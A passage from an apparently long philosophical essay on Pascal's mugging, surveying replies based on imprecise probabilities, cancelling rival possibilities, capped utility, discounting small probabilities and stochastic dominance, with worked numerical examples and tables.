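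Other defenders stay closer to the idea of a divided committee. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), Rinard argues that if an act is permissible on some of your probabilities but not others, it is indeterminate whether you may do it. It is therefore indeterminate whether you may turn down A, and likewise for B, but turning down both is definitely wrong because no probability in your range supports it. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas*, compares people with imprecise probabilities to people in moral dilemmas. As Bradley describes her theory, you identify with one member of the committee at a time and rarely switch, so you are unlikely to reject two bets in quick succession.

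Bradley objects to the theories of Moss and Rinard with a classic puzzle. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires red to be less likely. A worst-case chooser has both preferences, since the chance of blue could be as low as 0 and the chance of "not blue" as low as 1/3. This pattern is a common reason for using ranges. But when the two choices come one after the other, neither theory can account for it, because of the same feature that protects them from Elga's bets. Karge (2021) has since modified Rinard's approach to deal with both cases.

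Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions are too strong. On their view, as Bradley reports it, a good rule must never require you to accept a sure loss, but it needn't forbid every sequence of choices that leads to one. This standard is reasonable for someone who thinks some options can't be compared, though it allows you to turn down a guaranteed $5.

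None of this shows that Pascal is wrong to refuse the mugger. He faces a single offer, and refusing it is better if the man is lying. Elga's argument challenges his refusal indirectly, because it would require him to choose one probability function and so return to the first three options. After the errata, the argument no longer shows that every rule for ranges of probabilities fails. But the worst-case rule, which handles both Elga's bets and Bradley's urn, also requires Pascal to pay when the mugger threatens him.

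### Where the refusal stops

The mugger also asked what else Pascal would refuse to give probabilities for. Pascal could answer that his range reaches down towards zero only when no evidence bears on how likely a reward of that size is. Hájek and Jackson describe a case of Kaczmarek's that illustrates this. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and in exchange for your wallet she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. This is a long shot, but paying her seems much more reasonable than paying the mugger. Suppose weather records put the chance of snow between one in a million and one in 10,000, and the medicine would save five million people. Paying then saves between 5 and 500 lives in expectation, so the whole committee agrees to pay. The same goes for other long shots with a track record, such as close elections.

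Pascal can also give a range of probabilities when his evidence is poor. One of Elga's examples of a question without a precise answer is whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century. A sensible range might be wide, but it would stay well above zero, and every probability in it could justify the same precautions. A wide range is a problem only when different probabilities in it justify different actions.

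This boundary is blurred because evidence about rewards becomes gradually scarcer as they grow. A more serious problem is that, with unbounded utility, enormous rewards affect every decision. Suppose Pascal can leave the alley by a clean street on the left or one covered in broken glass on the right. Somebody who hands out 10¹⁸ happy days could be waiting in either. If some members of his committee think this is more likely on the left by 10⁻¹⁶, and others think it is more likely on the right by the same amount, then the expected advantage of going left ranges from about −100 to 100 utils. The harm from the glass is small by comparison, so maximality permits either street. Refusing to give a probability therefore affects ordinary decisions too, unless such possibilities cancel out, as Hiller and Hasan go on to argue they do.

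A recent debate about charity centers on a similar worry. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) defends indeterminate beliefs and suggests that they could leave us clueless about how our actions affect the distant future. We might have no reason to think that most interventions do good, do harm, or make no difference there in expectation. Grilo's post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026) recommends Elga's article of the same name. Grilo is unconcerned by this kind of argument because he agrees with Elga that probabilities should be sharp.

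Elga's concession about the worst-case rule weakens this reply. With sharp probabilities, Pascal would have an answer in the alley, but he might have to walk over broken glass because he thinks a benefactor is 10⁻¹⁷ more likely to be on the right, even though he has no evidence for that difference.

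## The reply that other muggers cancel the offer

Hiller and Hasan think that Pascal can have sharp probabilities and unbounded utility and still keep his wallet. In their telling, a Mysterious Stranger interrupts Pascal as he reaches for it and asks how anyone knows that the Boss and the others in the alley are on the mugger's side. One of them might have his own agenda and give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down.

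The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has argued that anything possible should get a positive probability, so he can hardly give it zero. The Stranger then asks him for a probability distribution over everything that might happen to Pascal if he refuses. The mugger replies that there are too many outcomes to think of and that the question isn't fair.

The Stranger is right that expected utility theory compares what happens if Pascal pays with what happens if he doesn't. Bostrom's Pascal compared the 100 utils he expected from paying with the 1 util his wallet was worth, which leaves out any chance of a huge reward for refusing. If refusing also has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of bringing him 10¹⁸ days, it is worth 100 + 1 = 101 utils, while paying is worth 100, so he should refuse.

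### How close the match has to be

Let d(x) be the probability that Pascal receives x days if he pays, minus the probability that he receives them if he refuses. If the wallet is worth w, he should pay whenever

x × d(x) > w

At 10¹⁸ days, a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ is already worth 1 util, the value of the whole wallet. If paying has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of bringing the reward, refusing therefore has to be at least 99% as likely to bring it. This may sound easy to satisfy, but the mugger can promise more:

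| Days promised | Largest difference that leaves Pascal his wallet | How closely the two probabilities must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | to 1 part in 100 |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | to 1 part in 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | to 1 part in 10⁸⁴ |

Pascal is safe from every promise only if d(x) never exceeds w/x. So d(x) must be zero or negative, or fall at least as fast as 1/x as the reward x grows. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can promise a reward large enough that d(x) exceeds w/x.

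Pascal can refuse without any cancellation if the probability of being rewarded for paying falls in proportion to 1/x, where x is the promised reward, and the constant of proportionality is small enough. If that probability has a floor or falls too slowly, he needs the Stranger's reply, and the probabilities of being rewarded for paying and for refusing must then match more closely as x grows.

Pascal later says he now thinks he is just as likely to get the bliss whether or not he gives up his wallet. People use "just as likely" loosely, so the two probabilities could still differ by enough to matter. Suppose there is a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that somebody will give him 10¹⁸ days whatever he does, and a further 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger will do so if he pays. The two totals agree to one part in a million. But the 10⁻¹⁰ chance is there whether or not he pays, so it cancels when he compares the options,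 and the remaining 10⁻¹⁶ is still worth 100 utils. Only rewards that Pascal would get for refusing and wouldn't get for paying can offset the mugger's promise.

### Pairing off the possibilities

Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when the agent has taken it into account in a decision. The agent needn't have thought of it individually, since a probability function can cover a long series of possibilities. They think the mugger's trick is to make remote rewards for paying salient but not the matching rewards for refusing.

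Pascal first suggests that each unlikely outcome is equally probable whether he hands over his wallet or keeps it. The Stranger replies that the wallet is more likely to grow wings in the mugger's home and land in the mugger's sink if the mugger has it. But if Pascal keeps the wallet, it might fly into his own sink instead, and as far as anyone can tell, this is just as likely. Each unlikely outcome of handing over the wallet is matched by an outcome of keeping it that has the same probability and the same value.

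Hiller and Hasan therefore hold that when a new possibility becomes salient, you can disregard it if you realise that a symmetrical possibility, which you had also overlooked, cancels its expected value. To disregard a whole series of possibilities, you need a second series that you can pair with the first one-to-one. "Discounting" is a slightly misleading name, because every possibility keeps its full weight and Pascal only leaves out terms that appear on both sides of the comparison. This differs from ignoring small probabilities as such, which Hiller and Hasan consider irrational.

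Their example of a small risk that Pascal shouldn't ignore is the greenhouse gas from a drive. The emissions might make the world slightly better, but they are more likely to make it worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drive has a 3 in a million chance of causing a harm of 100,000 utils and a 1 in a million chance of preventing an equally large one. Pairing removes 1 in a million from each side, leaving a 2 in a million chance of harm. The expected loss is 0.2 utils, which is a reason not to go on frivolous drives.

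The mugger tries to break the condition by dividing a large risk into small ones. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility has a tiny probability, so perhaps Pascal should discount them all and stay where he is. Pascal answers that his overall chance of being knocked out is lower if he moves away, but the mugger objects that each possibility should be assessed separately. The Stranger then gives the better answer that each possibility is less likely if Pascal moves.

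Suppose a 1% risk is spread evenly over a quadrillion instants. Each instant then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁷, below the 10⁻¹⁶ that Pascal gave the mugger, so a rule that ignored everything below 10⁻¹⁶ would ignore the whole risk. But if stepping back halves the risk, it halves it at every instant, so the probabilities with and without stepping back don't cancel at any instant, and the differences add up to half a percentage point.

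Hiller and Hasan's condition also separates the mugger from the warlord who will release a medicine if it snows in Los Angeles. Kaczmarek, who invented the warlord, writes that as far as he can tell nobody has seriously tried to explain why you may refuse the mugger but not the warlord. The condition may explain the difference, because a being who rewards people for refusing muggers seems about as believable as one who rewards them for paying, while no comparably likely story has you saving the same children by turning the warlord down.

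Other long shots are harder to classify. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who relies on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic. Hiller and Hasan say in a footnote that their reply works against him only if the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical counterparts. They believe at least some do, but leave their reasons for another occasion. The reply therefore doesn't settle whether a given long shot is a mugging, because someone has to decide in each case whether a counterpart exists.

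### Yudkowsky's objection

In a comment on Pentashagon's *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013), a user called Kindly suggests that the scariest mugging has no mugger. Even before Kindly commented, readers could have hypothesized that sending Kindly $5 would spare 3↑↑↑3 people from torture. Yudkowsky agrees that this is the core of the problem, then considers whether opposite hypotheses should cancel out.

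His first objection is that nothing guarantees an exact match. Under a simplicity prior, some hypotheses involve rewards as large as the busy beaver function, so their probabilities would have to agree to about as many decimal places. You could adopt the match as an extra axiom, but he thinks it would be false and make your probabilities inaccurate.

Under a simplicity prior, the probabilities of being rewarded for paying and for refusing can easily differ. Reversing one instruction in a program that describes a being who rewards people for paying turns it into a program for a being who rewards them for refusing. If the reversed program is one bit longer, it gets half the weight, so d(x) is half the probability of being rewarded for paying. This fraction stays the same however large x is, so d(x) never shrinks in proportion to the reward's growth.

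Yudkowsky's second objection is that an exact match wouldn't last. The hypotheses would have to "continue to cancel regardless of what random bits of evidence" you came across. Suppose Pascal gives both rewards a probability of exactly 10⁻¹⁶. He then notices the mugger's unusually steady gaze and thinks it makes the man 2% more credible. The probabilities now differ by 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is worth 2 utils for a promised reward of 10¹⁸ days, so he should pay.

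Hiller and Hasan mention that Yudkowsky rejects this kind of solution, and correctly add that he hadn't found a satisfactory one himself. But that doesn't answer either objection. The Stranger even concedes that if the two totals weren't equal, maybe Pascal should take the offer.

### Having no reason to favour either side

The Stranger argues for equality on the grounds that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of possibilities than from the other. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which you treat possibilities as equally likely when nothing you know favours either.

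This reply has a stronger defence than Yudkowsky's objection may suggest. The Stranger admits that some of the possibilities may be objectively more likely than others. But Pascal's decision depends on the difference he should expect. If he thinks the true difference is as likely to be 10⁻¹⁷ in favour of refusing as 10⁻¹⁷ in favour of paying, the expected difference is exactly zero. He doesn't need to estimate either probability to 14 decimal places, which would be hopeless. In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's story, Arnauld warns that reasoning reliably with such small numbers is very hard, and that a mistake between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ turns a bad deal into a good one.

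So exact equality can be a reasonable expression of ignorance. But the result of applying the principle depends on how Pascal lists the possibilities. If he lists only "a reward for paying" and "a reward for refusing", the two are equally probable. Suppose he instead lists three stories: the mugger rewards him for paying, a bystander rewards him for paying, or a bystander rewards him for refusing. If each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, paying is twice as likely as refusing to bring the reward, and the difference is worth 100 expected utils. Adding a fourth story, in which the mugger is testing him and rewards a refusal, makes the probabilities equal again. But Pascal needs a reason to include this story and to give it the same probability as the others.

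It is also doubtful that Pascal thinks the two sides are equally likely. If he did, the steady gaze should make him think one side is more likely. If he still can't tell which is more likely, he never thought they were equally likely, and the difference between their probabilities is better described as a range. If that range is −10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁷, the expected advantage of paying is anywhere from −10 to 10 utils, before the cost of the wallet. He would then be using imprecise probabilities again, and the rules for choosing with them are disputed.

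### What the mugger's word is worth

The mugger can reply to the symmetry argument that he is standing in front of Pascal and has given his word, whereas the rewards for refusing are "just idle speculations".

Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2007 post had already argued about this. One observed that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably cause enormous suffering in a world that simulates ours. Nobody avoids typing it, since it is no more likely to cause such suffering than to prevent it, and the commenter thought the same of giving in to the mugger's threat. Another replied that the mugger had at least said what he would do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third answered that this generalisation is about people. A mugger with powers from outside the world isn't a person in the usual sense, and one without them has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie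 told for profit. The second commenter thought that the correlation between what such beings say and what they do would be weaker than for people, but still above zero.

Hiller and Hasan defend the sceptical side with Bayes' theorem. In odds form, their footnote amounts to

odds of powers after the request = odds of powers before × P(request | powers) / P(request | no powers)

They don't give numbers, but we can supply some. Bostrom's Pascal thought the chance that the mugger had the powers was 10⁻¹⁵. If one in a thousand ordinary strangers in a dark alley would try this trick, but only one in a million beings with such powers would try to get a wallet, the last factor is 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³, or 1/1,000, and the probability of the powers falls to 10⁻¹⁸. If a being with the powers has a one in ten chance of keeping his promise, an offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth 0.1 utils, and Pascal would be right to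 decline it.

But the request lowers the probability by the same factor however many days the mugger promises, so he can bring the value of his offer back to 100 utils by promising 10²¹ days.

The footnote concerns how likely the mugger is to have powers, but it also leaves open what he would do with them, and d(x) depends on that. Suppose that a being with the powers who asks for a wallet has a 10% chance of rewarding payment and a 5% chance of rewarding refusal, perhaps because he is testing Pascal's resistance to bad arguments. If the probability of powers is 10⁻¹⁸, the difference is 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and a promise of more than 2 × 10¹⁹ days is enough to get the wallet. The mugger's word is worthless in the required sense only if the two percentages are equal. The oddity of the request may well make 10% and 5% poor estimates, but it gives no reason to think the two probabilities are equal.

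Pascal might answer that other beings, who haven't asked for anything, could reward him for refusing, and that the mugger's request doesn't make them any less likely. The Stranger seems to reason this way when he says that the mugger's story is no more probable than bliss from keeping the wallet. This could make d(x) negative, which would justify refusing. But suppose the chance of a reward was 10⁻¹⁶ for both paying and refusing before the mugger spoke, and his request divides only the chance from paying by 1,000. A reward is then more likely from refusing by almost 10⁻¹⁶. For a reward of 10¹⁸ days, that difference is worth nearly 100 utils, so Pascal should be willing to give up dozens of wallets' worth of happiness to avoid handing this one over. His decision would depend on remote possibilities just as much as if the imbalance favoured the mugger.

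*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* suggests that if vast amounts of happiness can be produced at all, there are probably better ways to spend money on it than giving the money to muggers. This related argument is plausible, and it doesn't need equality, only that the mugger's offer be worse than the best alternative. But it doesn't justify keeping the 10 livres, which is what Pascal wanted to do. If funding research into other dimensions has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of bringing about the same 10¹⁸ days, he should turn the mugger down and spend the money on the research.

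### Many gods and many muggers

Hiller and Hasan present their reply as the counterpart of the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. According to that objection, if the Wager gives you a reason to bet on Pascal's God, you seem to have the same reason to bet on any other god who offers an infinite reward. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. Hájek (2003) traces the many-gods objection to Denis Diderot in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*.

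A defender of the Wager might answer that most of these gods reward belief in some god, so you should still be a theist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two responses. First, the infinite reward doesn't have to come from a god, since a supreme pleasure machine could provide it whatever you believed. Second, one of the gods might be what the philosopher Michael Martin called a "perverse master", who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't. The Stranger's bystander, who rewards Pascal for turning the mugger down, has much the same role.

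The mathematics of the two cases is different, though. In the Wager, the perverse master can be far less likely than Pascal's God and still do the job:

| | Chance of a reward for accepting | Chance of a reward for declining | Expected reward for accepting | Expected reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite reward | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰ | infinite | infinite |
| 10¹⁸ days | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | 100 utils | 0.01 utils |

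If the rewards are infinite, the objection needs only one rival mugger with a probability above zero, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. If the rewards are finite, a rival who is 10,000 times less likely cancels almost none of the offer's expected value. Yudkowsky made this point when he introduced the mugging, writing that infinities are "featureless and blank" and cancel easily, but that finite stakes leave small differences.

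The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a rival god has to offer an infinite reward to cause trouble for the Wager. Similarly, an unlikely rival to the mugger has to offer a larger reward. A bystander with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would exactly balance the mugger's offer by giving Pascal 10²² days for refusing. Pascal can imagine such a person, but the mugger can also raise his promise or describe a bystander who gives 10²⁶ days for paying, so neither can settle the dispute by naming a larger number.

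Some philosophers doubt that cancellation works even in the Wager. Jackson and Rogers (2019) argue in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that the many-gods objection is a formal problem for the Wager, not a substantive one. Ord's number system is one change of formalism that could remove it. Ord gives an eternity in Heaven a value of kω, where ω is an infinite number, so a probability p of going there is worth pkω. A 1 in 1,000 chance of Heaven is then worth more than a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and the perverse master cancels almost nothing. The many-gods objection would then need closely matching probabilities, which is the same difficulty that the reply to the mugger faces.

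### When both sides are infinite

The Stranger's reply has to cover a series of remote rewards on each side. If both series have finite totals, Pascal can subtract one from the other. If both totals are infinite, their difference is undefined, and Pascal can't use expected utility theory to tell which option is better. Pairing seems to avoid this problem by cancelling terms before adding them up.

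But an infinite series can be paired off in more than one way. Suppose that paying might bring Pascal 2, 4, 8 or 16 days, and so on, with the probabilities from the St. Petersburg game, so that each amount adds 1 util to the expectation. Refusing might bring only every second amount, 4, 16, 64 and so on, each with the same probability as on the other side. Here are three ways to pair them:

| Pairing | What remains | Result |
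|---|---|---|
| Each amount with the same amount | 2, 8, 32, … from paying | paying is infinitely better |
| First with first (2 with 4), second with second (4 with 16), and so on | nothing | keep the wallet |
| First from paying with the 101st from refusing, second with the 102nd, and so on | the first 100 amounts from refusing | refusing is better by 100 utils plus the wallet |

Every pair cancels in expected value, and the last two pairings include everything on the side of paying. So a one-to-one function doesn't show that the two sides are equal, just as pairing each whole number with its double doesn't show that every whole number is even.

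The Stranger's first formulation avoids this, because it requires both members of a pair to have the same probability and the same reward. Only the first pairing in the table meets that standard, and it leaves half of the rewards for paying without a partner. If every reward had such a partner, paying and refusing would be the same gamble apart from the wallet. Refusing would then give Pascal at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of utility, which is a convincing reason to refuse. Expected utility theory doesn't provide that reason, though, because both options still have an infinite expectation. The match also has to be perfect or nearly so. If paying made every reward just 1% more likely, each term would favor paying by 0.01 utils, and infinitely many of these differences add up to an infinite advantage.

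Ord's method handles cases like this by going through the possible levels of utility in order and adding up what each contributes. In the example, the total at 2¹⁰⁰ days is 100 utils for paying and 50 for refusing, so paying ranks higher. If the rewards matched perfectly, only the wallet would make a difference. Pascal could adopt this rule, but Ord notes that ranking infinite values this way conflicts with the continuity axiom, one of the standard assumptions behind expected utility theory, unless probabilities can be infinitesimal. Hiller and Hasan's Stranger had promised that classical decision theory could handle all these cases as it stands.

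Their Pascal leaves the alley hoping to use the reply on the St. Petersburg game as well. He says that if he saw fifty heads in a row, he would worry that he was crazy or living in a faulty simulation, and he wonders whether he would then be just as likely to get the reward however the coin landed. As with doubts about the bank, a fixed amount of doubt wouldn't be enough, because his confidence that the prize depends on the coin would have to keep falling quickly as the run grew longer.

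## Giving up an assumption behind the dilemma

Pascal has to worry about how p(x) behaves because he also puts no limit on how good an outcome can be, maximises expected utility, and is sure that handing over his wallet would be a mistake. If he gives up any one of these commitments, he may be able to accept a floor on p(x). Philosophers have defended giving up each one, and a puzzle about trading explains why every option has a drawback.

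### The devil's trades

In Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), you are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour, you have made 50,000 trades.

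| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 99.1% |
| 9,205 | 10⁹²⁰⁵ | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 36,823 | 10³⁶⁸²³ | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

You almost certainly die that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such gambles has one of three unattractive features. On a timid theory, one of the trades is not worth making, however many years the devil offers, because at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. On a reckless theory, every trade is worth making, and for any certain good and any positive probability, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better. On the third kind of theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better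 than the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

These are the only choices. Suppose a big enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops leads from certainty to any positive probability, however small. By transitivity, a big enough prize at that probability is then at least as good as the original prize for certain.

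Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. One standard objection is that somebody who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, will pay a small fee for every trade and another to get the first ticket back. They end up with the ticket they started with, having paid 50,001 fees. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

Pascal is reckless, since each trade multiplies his expected years by 9.99. None of the probability functions he tried changes that. If his probabilities fall in proportion as the reward grows, he will refuse the devil's later tickets, but only because he doesn't believe the odds printed on them; if he did, he would take every trade.

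### A cap on utility

Suppose that no outcome is worth more than M utils to Pascal. An offer with probability p is then worth at most p × M, so he can refuse it without even hearing the figure whenever

p < w / M

With a cap of 10¹⁰ utils and a wallet worth 1 util, Pascal expects to lose by paying whenever the probability that the mugger will deliver is below 10⁻¹⁰. At Bostrom's 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's best possible offer is worth a millionth of a util. The Boss can't improve on this, because the days from her recruits count towards the same cap. Pascal can still learn from evidence, and paying may become reasonable if the mugger does something impressive enough to push the probability well above 10⁻¹⁰.

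But the cap only works if it is low enough. If M is 10¹⁸, an offer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ could still have an expected value of up to 100 utils.

Happy days can no longer all count the same. One function with this cap gives x days a utility of

M × (1 − e^(−x/M))

With M at 10¹⁰, the first few thousand days are worth almost exactly 1 util each, but 10¹⁰ days are worth only about 63% of the cap. This Pascal accepts nine of the devil's trades, which gives him a 99.1% chance of a billion years. He refuses the tenth, however long a life the devil offers, because he would lose a thousandth of his expected utility and could gain almost nothing.

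The drawback is that Pascal becomes nearly indifferent between very large goods. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a fair coin. Option A gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On the function above, the additional years are worth less than 10⁻¹⁴⁸ utils. Pascal should therefore choose A, giving up an even chance of 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

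He might say that he still considers 10⁸⁰ years 10⁷⁰ times as good as 10¹⁰, and that his utility function only reflects his dislike of risk. Expected utility theory allows this, since utility can have a cap even if value doesn't. Choosing A is then an extreme case of risk aversion, but the choice is no easier to accept, especially since the odds in this example are ordinary.

An upper limit also doesn't protect an agent against threats. Yudkowsky's original mugger threatened to kill people, and to resist him, an agent needs a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit especially hard to believe, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Similarly, killing one more person seems just as bad even if the killer has already killed a billion.

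Another argument for a cap is more theoretical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that rational agents have bounded utility because they would otherwise face the St. Petersburg paradox. The standard axioms of expected utility theory include continuity: if B is between A and C in value, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C were infinitely good, any chance of C would be better than B, so no such lottery would exist. With unbounded utility, one can construct a St. Petersburg game that is better than every finite prize, which violates continuity in the same way. But this argument assumes that the axioms have to cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The mugger's offer has only two, and Pascal can satisfy continuity for such gambles without a cap.

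Someone whose utility is capped can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't quite rule out that somebody faked the records. If the records are right, the world is already close to the cap, and a modest benefit for everyone alive adds next to nothing. If they are fake, helping a few people adds much more. Someone with capped utility might therefore choose to help a few people if the records are fake, which is very unlikely, over helping everybody if they are right, which is almost certain. Kosonen (2022) gives a related result in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. If the value of a population is the sum of the value of its lives, bounded theories sometimes recommend prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

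Finally, Pascal may not be certain that his utility should have a cap. Suppose he is 99% sure that it should and 1% sure that every happy day counts fully, and he averages the two views. The mugger's 10¹⁸ days are then worth at least 1% of 100 utils, or 1 util, and Pascal should hand over his wallet if the mugger promises slightly more. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that anyone who handles uncertainty about values with expected utility theory, and has any confidence in a reckless view, has to be reckless. Pascal can avoid this by refusing to average, but he then needs another way to make decisions when he is uncertain about his values.

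### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, changes the rule for using probabilities and keeps utilities as they are. He thinks expected utility maximisers can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and that we should therefore treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever is at stake. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter in 1714.

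In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a specific threshold. He observed that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within 24 hours, about 1 in 10,000 according to mortality tables, and concluded that we may disregard anything less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that what people ignore doesn't settle what they ought to ignore.

With any threshold above 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal keeps his wallet. Unlike an agent whose prior is zero, he still gives the mugger a tiny chance of delivering, so evidence can raise that chance above the threshold. But once the chance is above the threshold, he is as reckless as before. Under Buffon's rule, Pascal accepts 9,205 of the devil's trades and stops with a ticket that fails 9,999 times in 10,000. He would also hand over his wallet to any stranger who made an arbitrarily large promise, if he thought the stranger had a 1 in 9,000 chance of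 keeping it.

The other difficulty is that any risk can be divided into parts that are small enough to ignore. Hiller and Hasan's mugger did this by dividing a single moment of danger, and it also happens when somebody repeats a small risk. Suppose you get a sweet each time you accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. Under Buffon's rule you ignore the risk each time, so you accept every sweet. After 20,000 sweets your chance of being alive is about 37%, and after 100,000 it is less than 1%.

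The philosopher Nicholas Smith tries to prevent this by letting the threshold vary between decisions, so that nobody has to ignore half a million one-in-a-million dangers at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Yoaav Isaacs replied in 2016 that Smith's rule, combined with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes requires you to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Smith's argument for the rule also proves less than Pascal needs. Smith reasons that you may ignore sufficiently small probabilities because nobody has to be infinitely precise. If ignoring them is only optional, paying the mugger is permissible too.

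It isn't clear what counts as one possibility. A shuffled deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. Each falls below any sensible threshold, but one will occur. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. For each outcome, you ask how likely you are to do at least that well, or at least that badly, rather than how likely that exact outcome is. You then use the extremes at both ends only to break ties.

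This solves the problem with the cards, but the threshold still matters far too much. An option whose chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold is no better than one whose chance of creating a single life is just above it, even though the two chances differ by only a couple of trillionths of a percent.

Kosonen considers money pumps a difficult challenge for this approach, particularly one based on the independence axiom, which states that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y. Discounting with Buffon's threshold, for example, can violate this axiom. Pascal holds a ticket that gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million happy days if a twenty-sided die shows 1. His overall chance is 1 in 20,000, which is below the threshold, so he considers the ticket worthless. For a hundredth of a util, you offer him a ticket that gives him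 one happy day for certain if the die shows 1. That is worth a twentieth of a util to him, so he accepts.

You now roll the die. If it doesn't show 1, he has lost his fee for nothing. If it does, the million days have a probability of 1 in 1,000, which he no longer ignores, so he pays a second fee to swap back. Either way he is worse off than if he had kept his first ticket. He could escape this pump by foreseeing that he would swap back, but his preferences would still depend on whether he had seen the die.

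Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* applies rounding to beliefs rather than decisions. It argues that our evidence usually isn't precise enough to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. It adds that rounding as a decision rule gives bad advice, or none, when all of the options are below the threshold. Rounding beliefs gives Pascal a reason to dismiss the mugger's promise that doesn't depend on wanting to keep his money. But he has to be ready to undo the rounding if the mugger produces evidence, because conditionalisation can't raise a probability of zero.

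### Replacing expected utility

Pascal could keep small probabilities but give them less weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak discusses a function that squares them, so that a 1 in 8 chance counts as 1 in 64. A probability of 10⁻¹⁶ then gets a weight of 10⁻³², and the mugger's 10¹⁸ days are worth a hundred-trillionth of a util. But the mugger can promise 10³⁴ days instead, and his offer is worth 100 utils again. As long as the weight is above zero and utility has no cap, he can always compensate by promising more days.

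Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that doesn't multiply utilities by probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of payoff and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both have the same chance of paying at least $1 but only the first can pay $2. Almost everybody agrees that you shouldn't choose a dominated option. Tarsney suggests that this is the only requirement, so every option that isn't dominated is permissible.

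A rule that forbids only stochastically dominated options is too permissive on its own. In Pascal's case, refusing makes a payoff of at least 1 util more likely, and paying makes a payoff of at least 10¹⁸ utils more likely, so neither option dominates and the rule allows both. That result is acceptable, but the rule also lets you save 10 lives with probability 0.51 when you could save 1,000 with probability 0.5.

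Tarsney answers that your choice determines only a small part of how much value there will be in the world. The rest is background, and you are very uncertain about it. For example, a gamble might be equally likely to save two lives or lose one. For any level of total value, winning lifts the world over that level if the background was less than two lives short of it. Losing drops the world below the level if the background was less than one life above it. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If your uncertainty is spread out enough that the probabilities are about the same throughout both ranges, the gamble improves the chance of reaching each level, so it dominates doing nothing.

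The same reasoning gives a limit for the mugging. Let a be the promised reward and w the wallet. For each level x, compared with keeping the wallet, paying

- adds p × (the chance that the background is between x − a and x)
- removes the chance that the background is between x − w and x

Paying can never add more than p, no matter how large a is. Paying therefore can't dominate unless p is at least the chance that the background falls in any range one wallet wide. Tarsney estimates this limit as roughly 1 divided by the width of the range that contains the middle half of your uncertainty, measured in units of what you would give up.

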